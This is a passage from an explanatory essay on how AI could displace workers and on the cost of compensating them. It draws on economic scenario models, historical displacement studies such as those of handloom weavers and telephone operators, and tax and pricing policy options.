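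By 2030, AI performs 4 percent of all tasks in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one, including almost half of cognitive work. In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it performs, replaces the worker nine times out of ten and creates no new tasks for people. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the typical respondent's expectations gave results close to those of the substantial scenario.

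| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with the no-AI path | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Total labour income compared with the no-AI path | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
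| Total pay in cognitive occupations compared with the no-AI path | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |

The total bill is zero in all three scenarios. Even in the extreme scenario, labour's share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, which leaves total labour income almost unchanged.

The bill depends heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital such as data centres. When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, and less of the gain reaches wages. Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in its rental price. If it rises by only 1 percent, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21.3 percent above the no-AI path and labour's share is 41.2 percent, so the formula gives a bill of about 8 percent of GDP. If capital is available without limit at the old price, workers are ahead by about 7 percent of GDP. Nobody has measured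 this response for AI, and varying it changes the bill by more than switching between any two of Tabarrok's cases.

### Scenarios for the next thirty years

Dynan and colleagues look further ahead and ask how AI would affect the federal budget if tax and spending rules stayed the same. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for Congress, expects federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent thirty years later. Dynan and colleagues add faster productivity growth to that projection in all four of their scenarios.

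| Scenario | GDP after 30 years | Jobs | Who receives the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | +16% | No change | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | +16% | No change | Top fifth, from both work and capital | 126% of GDP |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | +16% | 2% fewer workers: unemployment up 1 point, participation down 1 point | Top fifth, from both work and capital | 126% of GDP |
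| Capital wins | +35% | 6% fewer workers: unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 points | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 126% of GDP |

Labour's share of GDP stays the same in the scenarios where GDP is 16 percent higher. When the gains go to capital, labour's share falls to around 44 percent or a little lower, because GDP grows by a third while wages stay flat.

The scenario in which inequality rises without job losses passes the Pareto test on income, since everybody outside the top fifth earns what they would have earned anyway. Many people would still object to it on grounds of fairness and power. In the scenario where capital wins, people who keep their jobs also earn the same as before, and only the 6 percent of workers who are no longer employed lose income. If they would have earned average pay, replacing that income would cost about 2.7 percent of GDP.

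The budget improves in every scenario, but debt still ends up well above today's level, so compensating people who are left worse off would need new revenue. In the scenario where everyone gains, 30 of the 39 points of improvement come from government spending, including pensions, growing more slowly than GDP, which voters may not accept. In the scenario where capital wins, doubling the extra productivity growth doesn't reduce debt any further, because the extra income goes to capital, which is taxed at a lower rate.

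### When the total is zero and people still lose

Suppose 100 workers each earn 100. AI raises the pay of 50 of them by 20 and cuts the pay of the other 50 by 20. Total pay stays at 10,000, so if GDP hasn't changed either, the formula gives a bill of zero. But compensating the 50 who lost pay takes 20 each, or 1,000 in total. If labour's share of GDP is 60 percent, that's 6 percent of GDP.

In the extreme scenario for 2030, cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less per job than they would have without AI and hold 21.5 percent fewer jobs, while wages in all other occupations are 33.6 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues estimate that keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would cost about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, its public pensions and health insurance for older people. By the same method, the cost is about 1.6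 percent of GDP in the substantial scenario and 0.1 percent in the modest one. In the extreme scenario, the economy gains almost three times what cognitive workers lose, which is enough to cover the compensation.

If AI advances less, there might be little gain left after compensating workers. Korinek and colleagues also model a case where AI is only as capable and widespread as in the substantial scenario, but replaces workers as often as in the extreme one and creates no new work for them, while capital expands slowly. GDP is then 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, and protecting cognitive workers' income would use up 84 percent of the gain. Full compensation would be impossible if more than a small part of the money were lost in transfer.

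Even a separate bill for cognitive workers hides losses within the group, because some keep their jobs at somewhat lower pay while others lose all their pay. The model also gives everyone in an occupational group the same wage, so an office manager who becomes an electrician immediately earns what experienced electricians do. In reality, the manager would probably start near the bottom. Workers who own shares, directly or through a pension, would recover some of their losses, but shareholdings are very uneven, and many of the people who lose their jobs will have few shares or none. The full bill depends on how much each displaced worker loses and for how long, which economists have measured for workers who lost their jobs to earlier technologies.

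## What displaced workers have lost in past automation

In the first years of the nineteenth century, a handloom cotton weaver in Lancashire could earn 20 shillings a week or more. By the early 1830s, weavers usually earned about 6 shillings. Prices had also fallen since the Napoleonic Wars, but by much less. The British cotton industry grew enormously over the same years, which is why handloom weavers are the standard example of people who lost from a technology that made their country richer.

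The power loom was only one cause of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Mechanical spinning came first, and cheap yarn created so much work for weavers that their number rose to around 240,000 in the 1820s. Plain weaving was easy to learn, so newcomers kept arriving and pushed pay down. Pay was already falling in 1813, when Britain had only about 2,400 power looms. Twenty years later Britain had about 100,000, and young people stopped entering the trade. Older weavers tended to stay at their looms and accept lower pay.

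Weavers were a small part of the workforce. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that, across all British workers, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Real wages made up most of the gap between 1840 and 1900, when they rose by 123 percent and output per worker rose by 90 percent, but few people who were working in 1790 lived long enough to see this.

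Other historians dispute the size of the gap. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, finds much faster wage growth, partly because he measures prices differently. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal Wages?*, object that the usual figures multiply a day's wage by a guess at the number of days worked. They use the pay of men on annual contracts instead, and find that incomes started growing much earlier. Crafts (2022), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output but finds that labour's share of income hardly changed. He attributes the lag to a rise in the price of what workers bought relative to the price of what Britain produced.

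Even if Allen is right, slow wage growth doesn't show that the average worker was worse off than they would have been without the machines. England's population roughly doubled in those sixty years, and wages might well have fallen without industry. The case that technology left people worse off is much stronger for the weavers than for workers in general.

### Comparing people who lost their jobs with people who didn't

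Modern payroll and tax records let researchers follow thousands of individual workers from year to year, which nobody can do for weavers of the past. The best-known study to use such records, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), compared changes in displaced workers' earnings with changes in the earnings of similar workers who kept their jobs. Suppose two people each earn 40,000 a year. One loses her job and later earns 34,000, while the other keeps hers and later earns 46,000. By this comparison, the first has lost 12,000 a year, although her pay has fallen by only 6,000.

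Jacobson and colleagues used quarterly records from Pennsylvania for 1974 to 1986 to study displaced workers who had been with the same employer for at least six years. To avoid counting people who had quit or done their jobs badly, the main estimates cover only those who left firms whose workforce had shrunk by more than 30 percent. Six years after leaving, these workers still earned 25 percent less than expected, and their earnings had barely recovered since the third year. The losses began about three years before the job ended, so a study that looked back only one year would have missed nearly half of them.

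How much workers lost depended heavily on their new job. Manufacturing workers who found another manufacturing job earned 18 to 20 percent less than expected, even if they stayed in the same industry. Those who left manufacturing earned 38 percent less. Even if the economy in all of Pennsylvania had done as well as Philadelphia's, the average long-term loss would have been only 30 percent smaller.

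These estimates may overstate the losses the layoffs caused. The comparison workers kept their jobs until at least 1986, but some of the displaced workers would probably have lost theirs later anyway. But the study also left out everyone who went a whole calendar year without wages, some of whom never worked again, and this could make the estimates too low. Workers who kept their jobs through a mass layoff fell behind workers at other firms, so comparing displaced workers only with their former colleagues makes the loss look about a fifth smaller.

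Later research confirms that the losses last, though many of its estimates are lower. Davis and von Wachter (2011) used Social Security records to study American men aged 50 or under who lost jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 2005 after at least three years with the firm. Those laid off while the economy was growing earned 25 percent less than expected in the first year and about 10 percent less ten to twenty years later. For those laid off in recessions, the loss was 39 percent at first and still 15 to 20 percent after ten years or more.

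*Long-Term Effects of Job Displacement*, which used survey data, found that workers' earnings fell by 25 percent in the year after a job loss and were still about 9 percent lower six or more years later. Much of the lasting loss came from losing further jobs, and workers who avoided this ended up earning only 1 percent less.

Losses also tend to be larger for workers who had been in the old job longer. According to *Policies to Reduce High-Tenured Displaced Workers’ Earnings Losses Through Retraining* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2011), workers in Washington State who had spent between a year and a half and three years with their employer were earning 10 percent less four years after losing the job, while those with more than six years were earning over 30 percent less. People on the minimum wage lose little in the long run, because their next job pays about the same. So the people who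 lose most are often those who were doing fairly well, and they may still earn more than many of the taxpayers who would compensate them.

### What one lost job costs over a lifetime

Daniel is 45 and handles insurance claims for $60,000 a year. He loses his job and, for the twenty years until he retires, earns 25 percent less than he would have. If we assume for simplicity that his old pay would only have kept up with inflation, he loses $15,000 a year, or $300,000 in total.

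A payment today could be smaller than that, because he could invest it. If r is the interest rate after inflation and L is the yearly loss, the sum that would replace twenty years of losses is

L × [1 + 1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + … + 1/(1 + r)¹⁹]

At 5 percent, the rate Davis and von Wachter use, the bracket comes to 13.1 and Daniel needs about $196,000. But he would have to take risks to earn 5 percent after inflation. At 2 percent, which is closer to what a safe investment pays, he needs about $250,000.

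| Lasting loss of earnings | Loss per year | Needed today at 5% | Needed today at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $9,000 | $118,000 | $150,000 |
| 25% | $15,000 | $196,000 | $250,000 |
| 38% | $22,800 | $298,000 | $380,000 |

A constant 25 percent loss is at the high end. Davis and von Wachter let the loss shrink over time and find that men lose 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment is below 6 percent when they lose their jobs, and 2.8 years if it is above 8 percent. Daniel would lose between $84,000 and $168,000 at their 5 percent discount rate. All these figures are before tax, and they leave out the harm that losing a job can do to people's health. Daniel would pay less income tax on his lower earnings, so part of the loss falls on the government.

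Most of displaced workers' lost earnings come from lower pay after they find work again. As a rule of thumb, Jacobson and colleagues attribute about 85 percent of the loss to this lower pay and 15 percent to the time spent unemployed. Unemployment benefits therefore don't cover most of the loss, however quickly they are paid.

Between 2007 and 2010, about 7 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years. If AI displaced a million people like Daniel in one year, paying each of them $250,000 would cost $250 billion, a little under 1 percent of American GDP. That is affordable if AI is making the economy much richer, but each additional million people displaced would cost another $250 billion.

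### When the cause was a machine

Most of these workers lost their jobs to recessions, foreign competition or bad management. Cases where a machine was clearly responsible are harder to find. One of the best is the automation of telephone exchanges, which *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies using census records.

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next twenty years, AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone network, replaced operators with mechanical switches across more than half of it. Smaller cities usually switched all at once, and similar cities often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent.

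Feigenbaum and Gross traced women who were already operators from one census to the next, using family trees to follow those who married and changed their names. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators in cities that didn't, and compared both groups with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods. The switch made operators over 25 about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all ten years later. Former operators who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the ones they would otherwise have been in. This figure uses the typical pay for each occupation, so it doesn't show whether former operators earned less than other women in their new occupations.

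Women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were just as likely to have a job as young women before them, because offices hired more typists and secretaries and restaurants hired more staff. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell much either, though the wage records are patchy. Much of the new secretarial work was in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before, which suggests employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. This happened less in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. The switch was also a fairly small shock, since operators made up only about 2 percent of young women's employment at any one time.

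*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) studied automation of all kinds in the Netherlands, from warehouse systems to self-service checkouts. It identified years when a firm's spending on automation, as a share of its costs, was at least three times its usual level, and compared the firm's workers with similar workers at firms that automated later. Workers who had been at the firm for at least three years lost a total of 9 percent of one year's earnings over the next five years.

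This loss is an average over everyone at the firm, including the many who kept their jobs, which makes it look small next to the American losses. In a 2020 draft, which put the total at 10 percent, Bessen and colleagues found that the loss grew from 1 percent in the first year to 3 percent in the fifth, so it probably continued after that. That year, 12.5 percent of the remaining workers left, compared with 8.8 percent at the other firms. The loss came from days without work, and people who found new jobs didn't seem to earn less per day. Benefits replaced only 15 percent of the lost income, even in a country with generous unemployment insurance. Recent hires lost nothing on average, perhaps because firms had chosen them with the new equipment in mind. Spending on computers didn't cause similar losses.

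Technology can also make it more costly to lose a job for some other reason. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used online job advertisements to measure how quickly each occupation was adding requirements for computer and software skills. Workers displaced from the fastest-changing occupations lost the most earnings. Overall, technological change accounted for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after a job loss. This is because a bookkeeper, for example, can keep doing her job with the skills she has, but once she loses it, every new bookkeeping job requires software she has never used. She then takes worse-paid work where her old skills are enough. In Braxton and Taska's summary of the research, people who changed occupation account for the larger losses.

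Even technology that helps workers do more can hurt some of the people already doing the work. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the text of patents with job descriptions to separate inventions that replace labour from those that make it more productive. Labour-replacing inventions lowered earnings growth for all the workers exposed to them. Productivity-raising inventions increased employment and total pay in the occupation, but older and highly paid workers still tended to lose.

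### What AI has done to jobs so far

The clearest sign of harm from AI is among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that after late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The gap remained when the researchers compared occupations within the same firm and when they left out technology companies. These checks tested whether the cause was instead rising interest rates or cutbacks at technology firms, which happened at about the same time.

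Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found that junior employment fell in firms that adopted AI compared with other firms, mainly because the adopters hired fewer people rather than firing more.

Other studies find that AI has had almost no effect on workers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI with official records, and found that chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average changes of more than 1 percent. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (The Budget Lab at Yale, 2025) found no clear disruption in the American job market as a whole. *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), written for Anthropic, found no systematic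 rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, though hiring of young people into exposed jobs may have slowed.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Young people in a few occupations are too small a group to move national figures much, and a firm that stops hiring doesn't lower the pay of its current employees. Most of the data also come from years when AI was far less capable than it is now, so they are weak evidence about its future effects.

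If the American pattern holds, AI will hurt newcomers more than existing staff, unlike the automation of telephone operators' work, when newcomers found other jobs and existing staff lost out. A graduate who would have become a programmer but now works in a shop is worse off than she would have been without AI, but she has no old salary to compare with her new one. Displacement studies would not count her, and a scheme that pays people only for losing a job would not compensate her.

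### If the next job goes too

How much displaced workers lost in the past depended on what other work they could do. Telephone operators could become typists, and steelworkers could drive trucks. AI could be different because it can take over many kinds of office work at once, including much of the work that a displaced claims handler would look for first. Daniel might then have to leave office work. If he lost as much as the Pennsylvania workers who left manufacturing, he would lose 38 percent and need $298,000 instead of $196,000 at a 5 percent interest rate. If nobody would hire him at any wage, he would need about $785,000, or a million dollars at 2 percent. Retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay in a new job, would do little for him because both depend on his finding a new job.

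A displaced worker might also lose several jobs in a row, each time moving to work that AI takes over a few years later. He would be looking for work alongside many others. Davis and von Wachter estimate that workers laid off when unemployment is 5 percent lose 18 percent of their earlier earnings in the third year, compared with 26 percent for those laid off when unemployment is 9 percent.

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, pay outside cognitive work rises by a third, so a construction or care job that would have paid $45,000 would pay about $60,000. Daniel could move into such a job without losing anything if he could do the work, someone would hire him at the full rate, and robots didn't take those jobs as well.

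Losses would also become harder to measure as fewer unaffected workers remained. If AI cut the pay of people who kept their jobs by 10 percent of their old earnings, and the pay of those who lost their jobs by 35 percent, comparing the two groups, as is usually done, would give a loss of 25 percent. That figure would leave out 10 percentage points of the displaced workers' loss and the entire loss of those who kept their jobs.

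## Raising the money without destroying the gain

Ana, the translator whose pay fell from 60,000 to 40,000, needs 17,400 a year to live as well as she would have without AI. In the textbook solution, the government takes this money from people who gained and gives it to her, using lump-sum taxes and transfers. Since these don't depend on anything people can change, they don't reduce the gain from AI.

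The amounts are hard to set. Even Ana can only guess what she would have earned without AI, and the government knows less than she does. If it asks, every translator has a reason to claim a large loss and every winner to deny having gained. *Limits to the Potential Gains from Economic Integration* (Hammond and Sempere, 1995) calls such transfers "incentive incompatible" for this reason.

The government could base compensation on earnings instead, but people can change how much they earn. If it promises to top up Ana's pay to 57,400, every extra 1,000 she earns reduces the top-up by 1,000, so she gains nothing by working. If she stops, the government's cost rises from 17,400 to 57,400. Covering only half the gap would give her a reason to keep working but leave half her loss uncompensated.

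A payment based on facts that are already fixed, such as Ana's occupation and pay in the year before AI arrived, comes closer to a lump sum. But her colleague who lost nothing would get it too, and, as Kaplow argued, people who expect such payments have less reason to avoid a declining occupation.

### Freezing the old prices

Dixit and Norman, in *The Gains From Free Trade*, showed that free trade can leave everyone better off without lump-sum transfers. Many economists had believed it was impossible to say whether everyone could gain without them. Taxes on what people buy and sell are enough, as long as the country couldn't have used trade restrictions to get better prices from foreigners. Hammond and Sempere consider the same method for other changes that make production more efficient, which would include a new technology.

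The method keeps all the after-tax prices that people face, including wages and dividends, at their old level. Only the prices that firms face can change. For example, suppose Ruth and Tom each earned 200 until AI raised her pay to 300 and cut his to 170. The government taxes Ruth's kind of work by 100 and subsidises Tom's by 30, so both take home 200 again. If shop prices are also unchanged, they will work the same hours and buy the same things as before, so neither is better or worse off. The government has 70 left, which it can use to lower the price of something they both buy, making them both better off.

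Nobody has to prove a loss, because everyone who does Tom's kind of work gets the same subsidy. But the government needs a separate tax rate for every kind of work and every product, and it has to keep changing the rates as market prices move. A new medicine has no old price to freeze. The method also uses today's living standards as its baseline, instead of how living standards would have changed without AI.

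A more serious problem is that frozen wages give nobody a reason to change jobs. If translators take home their old pay however little their work is now worth, they will keep translating and students will keep training to join them. *Trade Adjustment Assistance and Pareto Gains From Trade*, by Feenstra and Tracy Lewis, argues that when workers and capital can't move easily, freezing prices may produce no gain to share. It proposes adding a single subsidy for anyone willing to change industry. To set the subsidy without running a deficit, the government has to know how the costs of moving vary across the population, but not any one person's cost.

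### Compensating people through the income tax

Governments tax income rather than setting a separate rate for each occupation. *Generalized compensation principle* (Schulz, Tsyvinski and Werquin, 2023) works out how to change the income tax so that a shift in wages leaves everyone exactly as well off as before. If the government still has money left afterwards, the winners could have compensated the losers. This is a stricter version of the Kaldor–Hicks test because it counts the cost of moving the money.

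If taxes didn't affect wages, the government could cut each person's tax bill by the take-home pay they had lost. This would change the tax rate on the last hour of work, but a small change in that rate hardly affects anyone's well-being, because people were close to indifferent about working that hour.

But taxes do affect wages. Suppose AI cuts pay only for people earning about 60,000, and the government gives a large tax cut at exactly that income. Someone earning 55,000 then has a strong reason to work more to reach 60,000. If many people do this, they push down the pay for their own kind of work, which creates new losses. Compensating for those losses changes tax rates, which changes wages again. Schulz and colleagues follow these rounds until nothing more changes. The resulting tax cut starts small at low incomes and grows steadily up to the income at which AI cut pay, so some of it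 goes to people whose work AI didn't affect directly.

Schulz and colleagues applied the method to industrial robots in the United States, where firms added roughly one robot per thousand workers between 1990 and 2007. According to the estimates they used, this cut wages by 0.76 percent for workers at the 10th percentile and raised them by 0.06 percent at the 85th. The low-paid worker would need a tax cut of $70 a year, which is 97 percent of the lost income. The better-paid worker would also get a tax cut, of $58, despite having gained from the robots. The government would run a deficit of $145 per worker, $47 of it because the robots reduced tax revenue, so by this test the winners could not have compensated the losers.

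However, the estimates probably miss much of the gain. They come from comparing places that have more robots with places that have fewer, so they leave out benefits that the whole country shared equally, such as cheaper cars. Firms in the model also earn no profits that the government could tax.

The method has two weaknesses that matter more for AI. First, it is exact only for small changes. When Schulz and colleagues scaled it up for a shock to middle-class wages, it offset at least 95 percent of the losses from a 1 percent fall in wages, but as little as 78 percent for a 5 percent fall and 53 percent for a 10 percent fall. Ana's pay fell by a third, which is far more than any of these. Second, the method assumes that everyone with the same income has the same skills. In reality, a translator and a nurse can both earn 40,000, and an income tax has to pay both or neither.

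### Taxing the people who build AI

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Matthew Jackson and Zafer Kanik look for the people whose gains could pay for the losses. They divide workers into three kinds. Substitutable workers, such as translators and customer service staff, do work that AI can also do. Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, build AI and are useful in other industries too. The remaining workers, such as doctors and teachers, neither build AI nor compete with it. Their pay rises in line with GDP, so they need no compensation, and Jackson and Kanik leave them out of the tax calculation.

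In this model, people make AI, and its price equals the cost of making it. An employer can use either AI or a substitutable worker, so the worker's wage has to match the price of AI. As AI gets cheaper to make, the wage falls, even for workers who keep their jobs. Complementary workers get large raises because AI firms and other employers compete for them.

In the simplest case, the two groups are the same size and equally important in production, and only complementary workers build AI. Output is

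Y = √[(S + X) × C]

where S is substitutable labour, X is AI and C is the complementary labour that isn't building AI. Let A be the productivity of AI, meaning that one complementary worker can build enough AI to do the work of A substitutable workers. Firms start using AI when A passes 1. Until then, everyone earns 0.5. After that, complementary workers earn A times as much as substitutable workers, and the wages are

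Substitutable: 0.5 ÷ √A

Complementary: 0.5 × √A

Bringing substitutable workers back up to 0.5 costs 0.5 − 0.5 ÷ √A for each of them. Dividing this by the complementary wage gives the tax rate that complementary workers have to pay:

Tax rate = (√A − 1) ÷ A

| AI productivity (A) | Substitutable wage | Complementary wage | Tax rate needed | Complementary wage after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 |
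| 2 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 20.7% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 1.50 | 22.2% | 1.17 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 18.8% | 1.63 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 9% | 4.55 |

The tax rate peaks at 25 percent when A is 4. By then, three eighths of the complementary workers are building AI, and total output has risen from 1 to 1.25. Substitutable workers are back at 0.50, and complementary workers keep 0.75 after tax, up from 0.50 before AI.

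The rate falls after that because the payment never exceeds 0.5, while the wages that fund it keep rising. As A goes from 4 to 100, the payment rises from 0.25 to 0.45 and the taxed wage rises fivefold. Sharing the gains equally would cost complementary workers more, 37.5 percent of their pay when A is 4 and close to 50 percent when A is 100.

This result assumes that labour supply is fixed, so that everyone works the same amount whatever the tax rate and no money is lost in the transfer. In reality, some engineers would work less, retire early or move abroad. Compensation is hardest when AI is only a little cheaper than the people it replaces. When A is 4, complementary workers gain 0.50 and substitutable workers lose 0.25, so full compensation would be possible even if half of the money were lost in transfer. But when A is 1.21, complementary workers gain 0.05 and substitutable workers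 lose about 0.045, so losing more than 9 percent of the money makes full compensation impossible.

The tax wouldn't have to fall only on engineers. Jackson and Kanik point out that chips, energy, land and data could play the same role in the model as engineers if they are scarce and have other uses. Their owners would then share in the gains, and the government could tax those owners too.

If a single company controlled AI, its profit would at first be too small to cover substitutable workers' losses, though taxing it might seem fairer. When AI has only just become worth using, the company sells little of it, at a price barely above cost. The workers' losses are already larger, because the price of AI sets the wage for all of them, including those it hasn't replaced. In the simple case, when A is 2, the company's profit is about 0.03 and the workers' loss is about 0.08. When A is 4, the figures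 are 0.12 and 0.15. The profit covers the loss only once A reaches about 5.9, so until then the government would have to tax complementary workers as well.

A monopoly also makes the total gain smaller, because the company supplies less AI to keep the price up. When A is 4, output is 1.19, compared with 1.25 under competition. Substitutable workers earn more under monopoly before compensation, 0.35 instead of 0.25. But once the government compensates them, competition can leave all workers better off.

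### What each tax discourages

When people can change how much they work, save and invest, some taxes waste much more of the gain than others. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* compares taxes for an economy in which machines do a growing share of the work.

Taxes on rents, the profits beyond what a company needs to stay in business, waste the least, because the company will keep operating even if the government takes part of them. A cash-flow tax falls only on rents. It lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment immediately but gives no deduction for interest. Suppose a company spends 100 on a data centre that brings in 130 a year later, and the tax rate is 50 percent. The deduction saves it 50 in tax at the start, and it pays 65 in tax at the end. The government has in effect covered half the cost and taken half the revenue. The company has put in 50 and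 got back 65, which is the same 30 percent return as without the tax, so a project that was worth doing before the tax is still worth doing.

This works only if the government also refunds half the cost of investments that fail. Suppose ten companies each spend 100 on developing AI. Nine lose everything, and the tenth gets back 1,080. Investors as a group have put in 1,000 and earned an ordinary 8 percent, even though the tenth company appears to have made an excess profit of 980. A heavy tax on that company alone would have left the group with a loss. Korinek and Lockwood consider this the main problem with taxing rents, since part of a very high profit may be the reward for taking a risk.

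Land is easier to tax, because taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of it. The tax has to fall on the value of the site, not the buildings, or people will build less. Radio frequencies, satellite orbits and some unique datasets are similar. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if the gains from AI end up going to the owners of such things, taxing those things could compensate everyone else without distorting anything. Today, such taxes could raise only a limited amount.

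Taxing the ordinary return on capital is much more wasteful because it discourages saving. At a 5 percent return, 100 grows to 432 over thirty years. If the government takes 40 percent of the return each year, the same 100 grows to only 243. A constant tax on consumption takes the same share whether people spend now or in thirty years, so it doesn't penalise saving. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government that replaces a tax on capital income with a consumption tax can make everyone better off.

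But a consumption tax can create new losers if people don't expect it. A 25 percent consumption tax has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages combined with a one-off 20 percent levy on existing savings. Someone who has just retired with savings of 300,000 would lose about 27,000 in purchasing power to a new 10 percent tax on everything she buys. If she gained less than that from AI, the government would have to compensate her too. Consumption taxes also discourage paid work while people still have jobs, and they encourage people to evade tax or do things for themselves that they would otherwise pay for.

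Taxes on wages run out as labour's share of income falls. Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a government can raise from them, as a share of output, is

s ÷ (1 + e × s)

where s is labour's share and e measures how strongly people reduce their work when the tax rises. If e is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output when labour's share is 60 percent. When the share is 22.9 percent, as in Tabarrok's fast-growth case, the maximum is about 21 percent, and reaching it would take a tax rate of 90 percent. American governments already collect about 25 percent of GDP in taxes, so wages alone could no longer pay for what they do now.

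Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing capital, except when AI systems, or a few owners who already consume all they want, reinvest nearly everything and leave little consumption to tax. In their simplest model, the government should then take about 4 percent of the AI capital each year. A higher rate would give people more now but slow the growth of what they could have later.

### Taxing AI and robots

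Whether a tax on AI is a good idea depends on what the government taxes. A tax on robots or computing hardware falls on capital, so companies invest less. A tax on a household's chatbot subscription or robot cleaner is a consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing what households buy and exempting what businesses use, as value-added taxes in many countries already do for other products. A hospital would then pay no tax on the AI that reads its scans, so the tax would not lead it to use less of that AI.

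Several economists, including Arnaud Costinot, Iván Werning, Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, still favour some tax on automation itself. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) summarise the argument in *The Price of Intelligence*. If the government can't compensate workers well in other ways, a small tax on a technology that increases inequality is worthwhile, because it raises the wages of workers who compete with that technology. The waste from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so a 1 percent tax wastes about a hundredth as much as a 10 percent tax but gives workers about a tenth of the protection.

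This supports a small tax, which should probably shrink as AI spreads. Taxing a technology wastes more when it is widely used, while the tax can protect only the same number of workers or fewer. Lehr and Restrepo credit Costinot and Werning with this point.

In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find instead that the government should start taxing AI when cognitive workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs, which may happen only once AI can replace people across many cognitive tasks. The tax presumably keeps up pay for cognitive work, so fewer people leave it.

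Lehr and Restrepo themselves oppose a tax on AI when a few companies dominate the market. Those companies already charge more than AI costs to run, which protects workers in the same way a tax would. Adding a tax would mainly hurt customers, who are already getting less AI than they should.

### Cheaper AI

Lehr and Restrepo ask what an AI company should charge if it cares about society as well as profit. They imagine an AI that can replace workers at half their cost, and calculate the best price for it in each of 525 American occupations. A company that wants only profit would initially charge about 32 percent above its costs, while one that also values the benefit to everyone else would charge about 15 percent above them. Giving extra weight to poorer households barely changes the second markup, because people in low-paid jobs don't all live in poor households. The average American cashier,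 for example, lives in a household near the middle of the income distribution.

In *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies*, Korinek also argues that an AI lab can do more good by lowering its prices than by making large profits. Lower prices benefit customers directly, without the waste a tax causes. Governments could bring prices down too, for example by shortening patents. In a model by Korinek and Stiglitz, longer patents prolong high prices and encourage the invention of machines that replace workers.

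But lower prices don't compensate the people who lose most. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, workers whom AI can replace earn whatever the AI costs to hire. Someone who used to earn 60,000 would get 39,600 if the AI company charges 32 percent above cost, and only 34,500 if it charges 15 percent. The lower price makes the total gain larger, but this worker loses another 5,100 a year. A government that wanted cheap AI and no losers would have to pay more compensation and would have less profit to tax.

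### Slower adoption

Slowing AI down would give workers time to move to other jobs or retire, but how much this helps depends on how quickly they leave. Lehr and Restrepo assume that workers leave occupations exposed to AI at a rate of 4 percent a year. At that rate, 82 percent would remain in those occupations after a five-year delay, and 45 percent after twenty years. A delay of a few years would therefore mostly help people who were about to retire anyway.

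Delay would also deprive everyone else of AI's benefits in the meantime. Each year of delay saves Tom 30 and costs Ruth 100. Ruth would be better off paying enough for Tom to receive 30, as long as less than 70 percent of the money is lost in the transfer. So delay makes sense mainly when compensation is very wasteful, or when the government needs time to set it up. The case for delay also weakens as AI gets cheaper. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, when AI costs a fifth as much as a worker instead of half, even a company that wants to protect jobs should charge almost the same as one that wants only profit.

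### Steering AI towards helping workers

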